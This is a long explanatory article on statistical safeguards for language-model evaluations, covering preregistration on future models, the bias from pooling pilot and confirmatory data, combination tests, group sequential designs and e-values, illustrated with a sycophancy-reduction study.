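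The yes-or-no idea does carry over to small evaluations. Dwork and colleagues also showed that the risk of overfitting depends on how many different histories the answers can produce. Suppose the colleague with the sealed items reports only "significant" or "not significant", and the researcher stops at the first success. Before each new attempt there is only one possible history, a run of failures, so the answers cannot have steered her towards the quirks of the sealed items. Her overall false positive rate is then at most the sum of the significance levels she used. With four attempts at 0.625% each, it is at most 2.5%. This argument no longer holds if the colleague also tells her which items failed.

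All of this is meant to save items. When she can produce another 800 in an afternoon, a fresh set for each serious attempt is easier to run and explain, but she still has to report how many attempts she made.

### A model that does not exist yet

Readers have to take the researcher's word that nobody opened the sealed items, and no formula removes that weakness. In medicine, a plan registered before the first patient joins is credible partly because the data can't exist yet. But a researcher can query a model that is already on sale at any time, so the data could exist before the plan is registered.

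In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that a researcher finish her procedure on existing models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. She cannot have tuned anything to that model. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so it specifies the model families and what happens if a model returns too many unusable answers.

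They tested the idea on two tasks where a language model labels data with known true answers. In the first, the model decided whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or by AI. The reviews were older than the public chatbots, so they took the true share of AI reviews to be 0%. In the second, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. There was no intervention between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

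Thomas and colleagues imagined a dishonest researcher who wants to find many AI reviews, or a diet that works. They ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, decoding settings and whether the model was given one item or ten at a time. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They defined the mitigation rate as the share of configurations successful on one model that failed on the next model released.

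Across 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the results were:

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5 to 87.5) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7) |

They also followed their own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026, after running 14 of the models. The first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. When the imagined researcher chose either the configuration with the highest rate on the current model or the one that had succeeded most often so far, the mitigation rate was still at least 60%.

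These rates should be compared with the share of all usable combinations of model and configuration that crossed the threshold. In the food diary task, that share was 24%, and 27% of the hacks carried over. A configuration that had succeeded on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to succeed on the next, so the search had gained the dishonest researcher almost nothing. That is the best result the protocol could achieve. In the peer review task, only 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over. Some of those prompts seem to exploit a bias that several models share. For example, showing the model ten reviews at once crossed the threshold on three models in a row.

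Many of the diary hacks were probably noise. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that, both on the same model. Two of the 11 configurations used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed in a second setting that should have no effect at that temperature. Their results in the diary task differed by 2 pp on average and never by more than 4, whereas two separate sets of 100 pairs would differ by nearly 6 pp on average. A rerun at temperature 0 is therefore close to a copy, but its result can still vary enough to cross a threshold 3 pp from the true value.

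The result for Grok 4.20 is weaker than "six of seven" suggests because the six diary configurations were two prompts with three decoding settings each, which are far from independent tests. The study's main support comes from the 67 hacks across all the models, but even those reuse the same 200 items.

A safeguard that made every effect disappear would also have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues checked whether real effects survive. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day truly was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. When one model detected the effect, they measured how often the next model also detected it and how often the first model detected it again on resampled data. The two rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size. The protocol does require waiting for the next eligible model, and the median wait from a random day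 in the period they studied was about ten days.

They also considered whether a researcher could skip registration and wait for a newer model. Four of the six models released after their registration still allowed at least one hack, so someone who could search for hacks on the new model would probably have found one.

### When the claim is about one model

Anyone who studies interventions has an obvious objection to this. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the instruction reduces sycophancy in the model her company already uses. A test on next month's model doesn't answer that question, because the instruction could work on either model and fail on the other.

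The objection is correct, and the two kinds of study differ in how they use the model. Thomas and colleagues use it as a measuring instrument in their experiments. The number of AI-written reviews in the pile is the same whichever model counts them, so a result that changes with the model must be at least partly an error. The sycophancy evaluation measures the model itself, and its successor may truly behave differently, just as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B reacted differently to the same instruction.

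If a second model judges the responses, though, that judge is an instrument, and she can apply the protocol to it. She keeps her company's model as the subject, stores its responses, and registers that the first eligible judge released afterwards will score them. This protects her against having picked a judge that happens to favour the instruction, but not against a mistake that all judges make.

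To get new data on the model she is studying, a researcher can use items that do not exist yet instead of waiting for a new model. She might register that she will use the first 800 suitable false claims that a fact-checking site publishes after a certain date, and readers can check the dates.

If she wants to claim that the instruction works on language models in general, the next model is a fair test, but it is a sample of one. It may also show too little sycophancy without the instruction for a 5 pp reduction to be possible. Thomas and colleagues allow such eligibility conditions if the researcher registers them. She could require a sycophancy rate of at least 15% without the instruction, and measure it on the pilot items so that the confirmatory responses don't affect which model she chooses.

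If the effect fails to appear on the new model, the researcher can run the old model on the same fresh items to check whether the pilot result was luck or the two models differ. If neither model shows a reduction, luck is the more likely explanation. If only the old model does, she should compare the two effects directly, because two models that respond in the same way can easily produce one significant and one non-significant result.

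## What goes wrong when pilot and confirmatory data are simply pooled?

After both runs, the sycophancy researcher has 50 paired differences from the pilot and 800 from the confirmatory run. She could use naive pooling, which means analysing all 850 as one sample, as if she had made no decision between the runs. This is attractive because she has already paid for the pilot, and more items give a more precise estimate. If doctors wrote the items, 50 of them may have cost more than all the model calls together.

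*Can I combine pilot data with main study data?*, a page on the CBU statistics Wiki from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, allows pooling if the sampling strategy is the same and nothing has changed over time, such as the precision of the equipment or the questions in a test manual. For the sycophancy evaluation, this means that both sets of items must come from the same source, and the instruction, model version, judge, rubric and scoring software must stay the same. A provider that updates a model without changing its name would break the second condition.

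Neither condition concerns why she did the second run. If she continued because the pilot looked good, the pooled result will be biased even if the two data sets match in every detail.

She also gains little by pooling. The extra 50 items reduce the standard error from 1.77 to 1.71 pp and raise the power to detect a 5 pp effect from 81% to 83%.

### Two error rates for one procedure

Suppose the instruction does nothing, and she runs the confirmatory evaluation only if the pilot shows some reduction, however small. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the measured effects in the pilot and the confirmatory run, each divided by its standard error. With no true effect, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pooled result is

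$$Z=\sqrt{\tfrac{50}{850}}\,Z_1+\sqrt{\tfrac{800}{850}}\,Z_2\approx 0.243\,Z_1+0.970\,Z_2,$$

and she declares an effect if Z is above 1.96.

If 10,000 such projects each tested a useless instruction and all went on to the confirmatory run, 250 would end with a pooled Z above 1.96, which is the nominal 2.5%. Most of these 250 would already have shown a reduction in the pilot by luck. If a project's pooled Z is z, the probability that its pilot showed a reduction is Φ(z/4), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point and 4 is the square root of 800/50. The 250 projects have an average z of 2.34, which gives a probability of about 72%, so about 180 of them would have had a reduction in the pilot and 70 an increase.

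Her rule stops those 70 and all the other projects whose pilots were negative. The remaining 180 false positives are 1.8% of the 10,000 projects started, but 3.6% of the 5,000 that continued.

Both figures are right because they describe different groups. The 1.8% applies to someone who sees every project from the start, such as the head of the laboratory. A reader of published results faces the 3.6%, because the researcher never writes up the other 5,000 projects. If she left the pilot data out of the final analysis, the reader's figure would be the nominal 2.5%.

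*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) disputes the common view that questionable research practices raise error rates above their nominal level. In this example, whether the rate is inflated depends on which projects we count.

A reader who sees only the significant results may care more about how many of them are false, which also depends on how many instructions work. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 useless instructions and 1,000 with a true effect of 5 pp, and continues after every positive pilot. She would report about 18 false effects and 652 true ones with naive pooling, compared with about 12 false and 614 true using the 800 fresh items alone. Pooling therefore causes a small but real increase in the share of false claims, from 2.0% to 2.7%.

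### Why stricter pilots don't protect the reader

A stricter rule widens the gap between the two rates. If she continued only after a statistically significant pilot, false positives would make up about 7.6% of completed studies but only 0.2% of all projects started.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *Pilot-Dropping Backfires (So Daryl Bem Probably Did Not Do It)*, examined the same rule for a researcher who wants a false positive. Their simulated study had 100 people in each of two groups, and the first 25 per group served as a pilot. Without any selection, one study in 20 would be significant by chance, so a false positive would take 4,000 participants on average. If the researcher dropped every pilot with a p-value above 0.05, she needed about 50% more participants, because she also abandoned many studies that would have succeeded. With a threshold of 0.01, she needed about 18,000.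 Even a threshold of 0.30, which was close to the best, only reduced the number to about 3,400. They concluded that dropping pilots isn't a particularly worrying practice.

That conclusion depends on the cost of participants. In a language model evaluation, 18,000 responses may cost too little to deter anyone. The measure also doesn't account for the reader, who sees only the study that went ahead.

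Simmons and colleagues were more worried about what they call pilot-hacking, in which the researcher tries many analyses on the pilot, keeps the most favourable one, collects more data and applies that analysis to the pooled data. She then starts with a much more favourable pilot result and has to abandon far fewer pilots.

### The best of ten wordings

Selection does more damage when she compares several variants. Suppose she writes ten useless wordings of the instruction and tests each on its own 50 items. She then takes the one that scores highest into the confirmatory run and pools its pilot data with the 800 new items.

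The best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. If the winning pilot has $Z_1=m$, the pooled result is significant when

$$Z_2>\frac{1.96-0.243\,m}{0.970}=2.02-0.25\,m.$$

For m = 1.54, the confirmatory run needs to reach only 1.64 instead of 1.96, and the probability of that is 5.1%. The winner's lead varies, though, and an unusually large lead adds more than a small one takes away. Averaging over all possible leads gives

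$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}10\,\varphi(m)\,\Phi(m)^9\,\bigl[1-\Phi(2.02-0.25\,m)\bigr]\,dm\approx 5.3\%,$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve and $10\,\varphi(m)\,\Phi(m)^9$ describes how the largest of ten results is distributed.

If each pilot is as large as the confirmatory run, both results have a weight of 0.707, and the confirmatory run has to exceed 2.77 − m. At the average lead, this threshold is 1.23, and the confirmatory run has a 10.9% probability of exceeding it. Averaged over all leads, the probability is 14.4%.

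These figures assume independent pilots. If she tests all ten wordings on the same 50 items, she compares each with the same no-instruction responses, so their results tend to be positively correlated. The best result then stands out less from the others, and the error rate is somewhat lower.

### The bias in the estimate

The same selection inflates the estimated effect. The pooled estimate gives the pilot a weight equal to its share of the items, so with no true effect the bias is

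$$\text{bias}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1}}\times E[Z_1\mid\text{selected}].$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of items in the two runs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences (0.5), and the last term is the average $Z_1$ among the pilots she keeps. If she keeps every pilot that shows a reduction, that average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. These pilots overstate the effect by 0.80 × 7.07 = 5.6 pp on average. The pilot supplies 50 of the 850 pooled items, so the pooled estimate overstates the effect by 5.6 × 50/850 = 0.3 pp on average.

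| Pilot that she pools | False positives, 50 + 800 items | Bias | False positives, 800 + 800 items | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pilot | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Only positive pilots | 3.6% | 0.3 pp | 4.9% | 0.7 pp |
| Best of four wordings | 4.1% | 0.4 pp | 7.8% | 0.9 pp |
| Best of ten wordings | 5.3% | 0.6 pp | 14.4% | 1.4 pp |

The second row counts only the studies that continued. A larger pilot makes the final result more precise, but its chance error also has more weight in that result. If the instruction truly reduces sycophancy by 5 pp, requiring a positive pilot excludes fewer pilots, and the bias falls from 0.3 to less than 0.2 pp.

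Schuit, Roes and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses triggered by previous (false-)significant findings*, derived a similar bias for medicine, where one striking trial often prompts researchers to combine all the trials on a treatment (a meta-analysis). With no true effect and a one-sided level of 5%, the significant trials have an average Z of 2.07 and the others of −0.108. If one of five equally large trials is significant, the average is

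$$\frac{4\times(-0.108)+2.07}{5}\approx 0.33.$$

Schuit and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of ten trials. When two of the ten trials were falsely significant, the false positive rate was 23% instead of 5%. This happens by chance in only about 7% of such sets, and the rate across all the simulated meta-analyses was the nominal 5%. The problem for readers is again that someone chose which sets to analyse. When Schuit and colleagues subtracted the calculated bias, the rate fell to 5% or less. The correction needs a known threshold, and a researcher who continued because the pilot "looked promising" cannot supply one.

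### Which decisions between the runs are harmless?

A decision does not raise the error rate if it cannot depend on whether the instruction seemed to work. For example, the researcher might decide in advance to continue if the software can read at least 95% of the responses in each condition. If the responses meet this threshold and she changes nothing, she can usually pool the data and keep the error rate close to the nominal 2.5%.

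Queen Mary University of London's guide *Resources for pilot and feasibility studies* describes traffic-light rules for clinical trials. Green means proceed, amber means change something first, and red means stop. After an amber result, the pilot data come from a different procedure than the confirmatory data, so the researcher should leave them out.

A rule based on the effect is also acceptable if she fixes it in advance and reports every run, including those she stopped. The reader can then count all the projects, which gives a rate of 1.8%. The estimates from the completed studies are still too high on average, but if the reader adds up the paired differences from all projects, item by item, the losses in the stopped pilots offset the excess in the completed studies.

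A researcher can use the pilot to set the final sample size. In a clinical trial, an internal pilot is the first part of the main trial, and its data count towards the result. Statisticians control the error rate by estimating the variance from the pilot data without looking at the effect (a blinded estimate).

This is easy to do with paired scores of 0 and 1. A script reports how many of the first 50 items changed their score, but not in which direction. If the number is 13, the sample-size formula gives 808 items, so she runs another 758 and analyses all of them together. With no true effect, each changed item is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration, however many items changed. In symbols,

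$$P(d=1\mid d\neq 0)=\tfrac12,$$

where d is the paired difference. The number of changes therefore tells her nothing about whether luck is on her side. An exact test that compares the improvements with the deteriorations (McNemar's test) keeps its 2.5%.

This conflicts with the advice to read the pilot responses closely, because anyone who reads them with the conditions visible will soon notice which way the result is going. A researcher can read one set of items to find faults, discard it, and start the blinded count on another. When 50 items cost a few cents, this is much easier than trying not to notice the result.

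Other decisions use the direction of the effect, and some are more damaging than they look.

Suppose the researcher drops every pilot item on which the model got worse. If the intervention has no true effect, the model improves on about six of the 50 pilot items and gets worse on about six, so dropping the worse ones adds about six to the total of the paired differences. The pooled total needs to reach only about 28 to be significant. Her false positive rate rises to about 6%, higher than when she picks the best of ten wordings, even though she dropped items only from the pilot.

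**A changed outcome.** If she scores the pilot with two unrelated measures, keeps the more favourable one and pools, the false positive rate is about 3.3%. If she chooses after all 850 items are in, it is 1 − 0.975² = 4.9%. Two judges scoring the same responses would usually agree more than unrelated measures do, so the inflation would be smaller.

In an **undisclosed restart**, she discards a disappointing pilot, draws 50 new items and repeats this until a pilot shows a reduction. Every project now reaches the confirmatory run, so the false positive rate is 3.6% even over all projects started. She needs only two pilots on average. If she instead waits for a statistically significant reduction, she needs about 40 pilots, or 2,000 items, and the false positive rate is 7.6%.

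### The dispute over pooling one's own studies

A bias of 0.3 pp is small compared with a standard error of 1.7 pp, but it matters more if she combines many studies with the same bias, because only the standard error shrinks. Psychologists have debated this problem in internal meta-analysis, where researchers combine several of their own studies in one paper.

The usual method averages the studies' effects, giving each a weight of

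$$W_j=\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard error of study j and τ measures how much the true effect varies between studies. If τ is zero, the confirmatory run gets 16 times the pilot's weight, so the result is the same as naive pooling. If τ is 3 pp, the pilot's share rises from 6% to 17%, and a lucky pilot does nearly three times as much damage. A more elaborate meta-analysis is therefore no cure for selection.

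Goh, Hall and Rosenthal (2016), in *Mini Meta-Analysis of Your Own Studies*, encourage researchers to combine their studies in this way. They think people hold back because they wrongly believe that a meta-analysis of a few studies is not legitimate and that it requires expert help. A textbook section, *Internal meta-analysis*, also recommends it because the overall effect matters more than the number of significant results. It adds that one person's studies are usually more alike than studies from different papers, and that the raw data are always available.

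Pooling can change a paper's conclusion. *99% Impossible* (Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2019) describes a paper with 18 studies, only two of which were significant, both just below the 0.05 threshold. The combined result had a p-value below 0.001. Such a result is legitimate if researchers report every study and plan every analysis in advance, because many weak results in the same direction are strong evidence together. Vosgerau and colleagues doubt that researchers often meet these conditions.

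Small departures matter because their effects accumulate when studies are pooled. Suppose a researcher analyses each study in two unrelated ways and reports the better result. If there is no true effect, the better result averages 0.56 standard errors above zero, and the false positive rate of a single study rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. If she combines k equally large studies, the combined Z averages 0.56√k, which is 1.26 for five studies and 1.78 for ten. Its standard deviation is 0.83, so it exceeds 1.96 about 20% of the time with five studies and 42% with ten.

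Vosgerau and colleagues got the same 20% when they simulated five such studies. They also simulated researchers who tried up to four related analyses per study, and researchers who ran eight studies and reported the best five:

| Selection, with no true effect | Studies combined | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra analyses that raise a single study's rate from 2.5% to 6% | 10 | 52% |
| Extra analyses that raise it from 2.5% to 8% | 10 | 83% |
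| Best five of eight studies, one analysis each | 5 | 19% |
| Best five of eight studies, better of two analyses | 5 | 65% |

Requiring each study to be significant on its own is a far stricter test than requiring only the combined result to be significant. Vosgerau and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Trust Internal Meta-Analysis*, calculated that a researcher who runs ten studies of a nonexistent effect has a 1 in 451,398 chance of getting five significant ones, but a 33% chance of getting a significant result by combining the best five.

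A reviewer objected that people might select less consistently than in the simulations. A researcher who fails to reach significance with her extra analyses might go back to her original one, which would make the combined bias smaller. Vosgerau and colleagues find this unrealistic because the person who preferred the better analysis in each study also carries out the meta-analysis. They admit that they cannot prove how much selection takes place, and argue that readers can't know either.

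Pooling can inflate the false positive rate even when every study is reported, if the researcher uses the results to decide when to stop. *Meta-analysis to integrate effect sizes within a paper* (Ueno, Fastrich and Murayama, 2016) describes a researcher whose first two studies just miss significance when combined. She runs a third, the combined result becomes significant, and she publishes all three. She would have stopped earlier if the result had been significant earlier, so she had several chances of getting a false positive. In the sycophancy example, suppose the researcher runs 800 items, adds another 800 if the result is not significant, and tests the pooled data at the same level. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, and both would give one in about 0.8% of cases, so her overall rate is 2.5 + 2.5 − 0.8 = 4.2%. With up to five such batches, it is about 7%.

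As Ueno and colleagues point out, Geoff Cumming, whose work made internal meta-analysis popular, recommended it for estimating effects with narrower confidence intervals and rejected significance tests altogether. This only partly solves the problem, because many readers check whether the interval includes zero, which amounts to a significance test. And if the studies are selected, the narrower interval is centered on an inflated estimate.

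A false positive from pooled data is hard to correct by adding new data. Vosgerau and colleagues took the false positives from their ten-study simulation with the 83% rate and added an unbiased replication of one study. The combined result stayed significant 89% of the time. When they added unbiased replications of all ten studies at their original size, it stayed significant 47% of the time. Few psychologists have the resources to replicate ten studies, but the sycophancy researcher can rerun all of hers on fresh items in a day. She should then analyse the new runs on their own, because pooling them with the old ones would keep the old bias.

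Vosgerau and colleagues argue that an internal meta-analysis is plausibly valid only if the researchers preregistered every study, followed those plans in all essentials, and decided which studies to include before running any of them. Large replication projects in which many laboratories run the same study seem to meet this standard. A language model evaluation can meet it easily. The researcher can list ten models, fix one set of items and one analysis, and have a script test every model and combine all the results, including those from models on which the instruction fails.

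## Which methods let the pilot count towards the result?

The baseline is to leave the pilot out. The researcher tests the 800 confirmatory items alone at the 2.5% level and reports the pilot separately, as the basis for her decisions. Because the 800 items are new, nothing she did after seeing the pilot can raise the test's false positive rate, whether she picked the best of ten wordings, replaced the judge or doubled the planned number of items. The test has 81% power to detect a 5 pp effect, but the 50 pilot items out of her total of 850 don't count towards the result.

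Any other method is worth using only if it improves on this baseline. Each one requires her to fix something in advance, and she would gain little from it with a pilot this small. She would gain more if the pilot made up a good share of the data.

### Combination tests

A combination test calculates a separate p-value for each run and combines the two by a rule fixed in advance. It assumes that if the instruction has no effect, the pilot p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the confirmatory p-value, whatever the pilot showed. Using new items from the same source for the confirmatory run satisfies this assumption, at least approximately.

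Fisher's product rule multiplies the two p-values. Bauer and Köhne proposed it in 1994 for trials that researchers redesign after an interim analysis. If the instruction does nothing, the probability that the product is at most c is

$$P(p_1p_2\le c)=c\,(1-\ln c),$$

which equals 2.5% when c is 0.0038. So she declares an effect if the product is no larger than 0.0038.

The inverse normal rule first converts each p-value into the number of standard errors it corresponds to, and then takes a weighted sum:

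$$Z=w_1Z_1+w_2Z_2,\qquad w_1^2+w_2^2=1.$$

She declares an effect if Z is above 1.96. She must choose the weights before the pilot. The natural choice is the square root of each run's planned share of the items, which gives weights of 0.243 and 0.970.

Suppose the confirmatory run has a p-value of 0.02, which corresponds to 2.05 standard errors. If the pilot's p-value was 0.10, or 1.28 standard errors, then Z is 0.243 × 1.28 + 0.970 × 2.05 = 2.30, and the combined p-value is about 0.011. A pilot p-value of 0.70 means that the pilot leaned slightly the wrong way, and the result changes:

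| | Pilot p = 0.10 | Pilot p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory run alone | p = 0.02, effect declared | p = 0.02, effect declared |
| Inverse normal rule | p = 0.011, effect declared | p = 0.031, no effect declared |
| Product rule, limit 0.0038 | product 0.002, effect declared | product 0.014, no effect declared |

In the right-hand column, her result would have been significant without the pilot. She will be tempted to leave it out after the fact, and to count it whenever it helps. If she reports whichever looks better, the confirmatory run alone or the inverse normal rule, her false positive rate is about 3.1%. With the product rule in place of the inverse normal rule, it is 3.9%. She therefore has to decide whether the pilot counts before she sees the pilot's result.

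Under the inverse normal rule, a pilot p-value below about 0.40 makes it easier for the confirmatory run to succeed. The product rule requires a pilot p-value below about 0.15 for the same benefit, because it gives the 50-item pilot the same weight as the 800-item confirmatory run. For a true effect of 5 pp, the inverse normal rule has 83% power and the product rule has 77%, which is less than she would get by discarding the pilot. The product rule makes more sense when the two runs are similar in size.

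With these weights, Z is the same as under naive pooling in the previous section. The two methods differ when she changes the size of the confirmatory run after seeing the pilot. Under naive pooling, the weights change with the size of the run, so she can use the pilot result to choose a size that raises her chance of significance. If the instruction is useless and its pilot gave a p-value of 0.10, the pooled result has a 4.5% chance of being significant with 800 more items, but a 6.9% chance with 67 more. After a bad pilot, a huge run would improve her chances by diluting the pilot result. If she always chose the most favourable size, and stopped after the pilot when it was significant, her false positive rate would be 6.2% over all projects started. Under the inverse normal rule, the weights stay at 0.243 and 0.970 whether she runs 67 items or 5,000, and the false positive rate stays at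 2.5%.

The 2.5% false positive rate is for all the projects she starts. If she abandons those with unpromising pilots and readers see only the rest, the rate among the studies they see is still 3.6%, as it was with naive pooling. A combination test protects against changes to the second run but doesn't correct for unpublished pilots.

The combined p-value also doesn't show whether both runs tested the same thing. If the researcher rewords the instruction after the pilot, the combined p-value tests the hypothesis that neither version works. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one version works. Her evidence that the new version works comes from the confirmatory run alone.

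### Adjusting the pilot when it chose the wording

If the pilot compared four wordings and she took the best one forward, its p-value is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She has to adjust it before she combines it with anything. When k wordings do nothing and each has its own items, the probability that the smallest of their p-values is at or below p is

$$p_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-p)^k.$$

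If the best of four wordings has a pilot p-value of 0.03, adjusting for the selection raises it to 0.115. With a confirmatory p-value of 0.02, the inverse normal rule then gives a combined p-value of 0.011, and the product of the two p-values is 0.0023, so the result is significant under both rules. With ten wordings, the adjusted pilot p-value would be 0.26. The inverse normal rule would give 0.016, which is still significant, but the product would be 0.0053, which is above the limit for significance.

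The formula is somewhat too strict when all the wordings share the same 50 items. A common alternative, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of wordings and capping the result at 1, works badly with the inverse normal rule. If the smallest p-value among four wordings were 0.25, the adjusted value would be 1, which corresponds to minus infinity standard errors, and no confirmatory result could then make the combined result significant.

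She can choose a wording other than the highest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring wording makes the model refuse to discuss medicine, she can choose the runner-up and put the runner-up's own p-value into the formula. She still has to count every wording she tried, including the one she gave up on after five responses.

### Planned looks at accumulating data

The researcher in the previous section who tested 800 items and added another 800 if the result was not significant had a false positive rate of 4.2%. A group sequential design allows such repeated tests because the researcher plans them in advance and raises the significance thresholds. It suits a study in which the researcher decides after each test whether to continue but changes nothing else.

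Two sets of thresholds are in common use. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to the usual 1.96 at the end. For one extra look halfway through the confirmatory run, they work out as follows:

| Design | Threshold at 400 items | Threshold at 800 items | Power for 5 pp | Average items used if the effect is 5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
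| One test | none | 1.96 | 81% | 800 |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 76% | about 630 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 80% | about 715 |

A study that uses O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds loses almost no power but rarely stops early. If each item is a long agent task that costs several dollars, saving 85 to 170 items may be worth the trouble. If all 800 items cost a dollar in total, she may as well run them all and test once.

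A 50-item pilot can be the first look in a group sequential design. At 50 of 850 items, an O'Brien–Fleming threshold would be about eight standard errors, so in practice the pilot could never end the study with a success. The final threshold would then stay at 1.96 standard errors. The researcher could still stop after a poor pilot, which lowers the false positive rate across all projects. But if the instruction, judge or scoring rule changes after the pilot, the pilot and the confirmatory run are no longer part of the same group sequential study.

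ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, covers only trial changes that the sponsor planned before the start. According to the draft, the sponsor must set criteria for early success or rules for combining the stages in advance to control the false positive rate. The draft also warns of two problems. Changing the sample size in response to the measured effect can more than double the false positive rate if the analysis ignores the change, which is consistent with the 6.2% above. Trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the data are extreme.

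ICH doesn't require sponsors to follow their own decision rule strictly. In one example, a trial plans to pick the more effective of two doses halfway through, but the higher dose turns out to have an unexpected safety problem. The draft recommends methods that stay valid if the sponsor departs from the rule for such a reason. Combination tests stay valid in this case, so she may choose the runner-up wording.

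The ICH E20 guideline was still a draft in mid-2026. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and industry groups praise the guideline overall but object to having to justify an adaptive design more than a conventional one. The ICH Assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline at its June 2026 meeting, but *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among the other guidelines that progressed. The next Assembly is scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*), so anyone who cites E20 after that should check its status.

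The industry's complaint makes sense for trials, where a separate second study can take years. But for most language model evaluations, a researcher who wants her pilot to count towards the result should be able to explain why she can't just write 50 more items.

### E-values

Combination tests and group sequential designs both end at a planned point. If the final result narrowly misses significance, a researcher can't add more items and test again. With e-values, she can keep adding items and retesting.

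An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) sets out the two properties that matter here. First, a test that rejects when the e-value is at least 1/α has a false positive rate of at most α, so keeping the rate to 2.5% requires an e-value of at least 40. This holds because a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 40 at most one time in 40. Second, the product of independent e-values is also an e-value.

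An e-value can be thought of as the result of a bet. A researcher starts with one dollar and bets on each item whose score changes. If she expects 60% of the changes to be improvements, as in the 800-item table of the first section, she multiplies her money by 1.2 for each improvement and by 0.8 for each deterioration. If the instruction is useless, improvements and deteriorations are equally likely, so the multipliers average to 1 and she can get rich only by luck.

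The pilot with eight improvements and five deteriorations turns her dollar into

$$1.2^8\times 0.8^5\approx 1.4.$$

The confirmatory run with 121 improvements and 81 deteriorations gives about 54, and the product of the two is 76.

A bad pilot counts against her here too. A pilot with five improvements and eight deteriorations gives about 0.4. If the confirmatory run then gives 60, the product is 24, short of the required 40, although 60 alone would have been enough. She can't drop the pilot now, but she can keep testing new items until the product reaches 40, even if she hadn't planned a third run. If the true effect is 5 percentage points, she will need a little over 100 more items on average. If the instruction is useless, the probability that the product ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5%, however many times she checks.

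This freedom reduces power. The result of 121 to 81 has an ordinary p-value of about 0.002, yet its e-value of 54 only just passes the threshold. Her power to detect a 5 pp effect is about 54% if she tests once, after 800 items, and about two thirds if she stops as soon as the product passes 40. To get 80%, she would need to allow for up to about 1,070 items, though with a true 5 pp effect she would use only about 640 on average because many runs finish early.

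The size of the bet matters a lot, and the pilot is a poor guide to it. Suppose the pilot had ten improvements and three deteriorations, a reduction of 14 pp. If she bet as though 77% of the changes would be improvements, the same confirmatory run of 121 to 81 would leave her with about 0.00003 instead of 54. She would still control her false positive rate, but she would have little chance of finding the effect. A bet based on the smallest effect worth detecting is safer. She can also split her dollar between several bets, because the average of e-values is also an e-value.

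The researcher must fix each bet before she sees the item it applies to. If she uses the pilot to set the size of a bet, she therefore can't use that bet to calculate an e-value from the pilot. If she used the pilot to choose among four wordings, she can divide the winner's e-value by four, which never gives more than the average of the four e-values.

### Sequential evaluations of language models

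Several groups have recently brought these methods to language models, partly because it is easy to watch evaluation results as they come in. API runs often stop early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or someone looks at interim results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models that read images understand price charts, describes how to use e-values for such runs. Its items come in related groups, so it bets on each group's average score instead of on single items. If the sycophancy researcher writes ten items around each false claim, she should likewise bet on the average score for each claim.

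The largest numerical demonstration is *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models on four benchmarks and ran each benchmark repeatedly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always among three closely matched models. The paper's method multiplies evidence across complete runs and limits the probability of ever reporting a false difference between any two models. After two runs of GSM8K, it had identified the better model in 41 of the 45 pairs. It needed 67% fewer runs than the strongest competing method.

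Rerunning a fixed benchmark can mislead a procedure that bets item by item, a problem that fresh items don't create. Two models may be equally good on average while one is reliably better on some items and the other on the rest. The procedure can then gain wealth by betting more on the items that favour one model, even though the average difference is zero. Gao and colleagues prevent this by making the stake on each group of items proportional to the group's share of the benchmark. They allow pilot data to set the stakes only if those data are independent of the runs that count, and they note that different random seeds don't guarantee independence if the runs share a cache. Their result, like any from rerunning the same items, applies only to the fixed benchmark.

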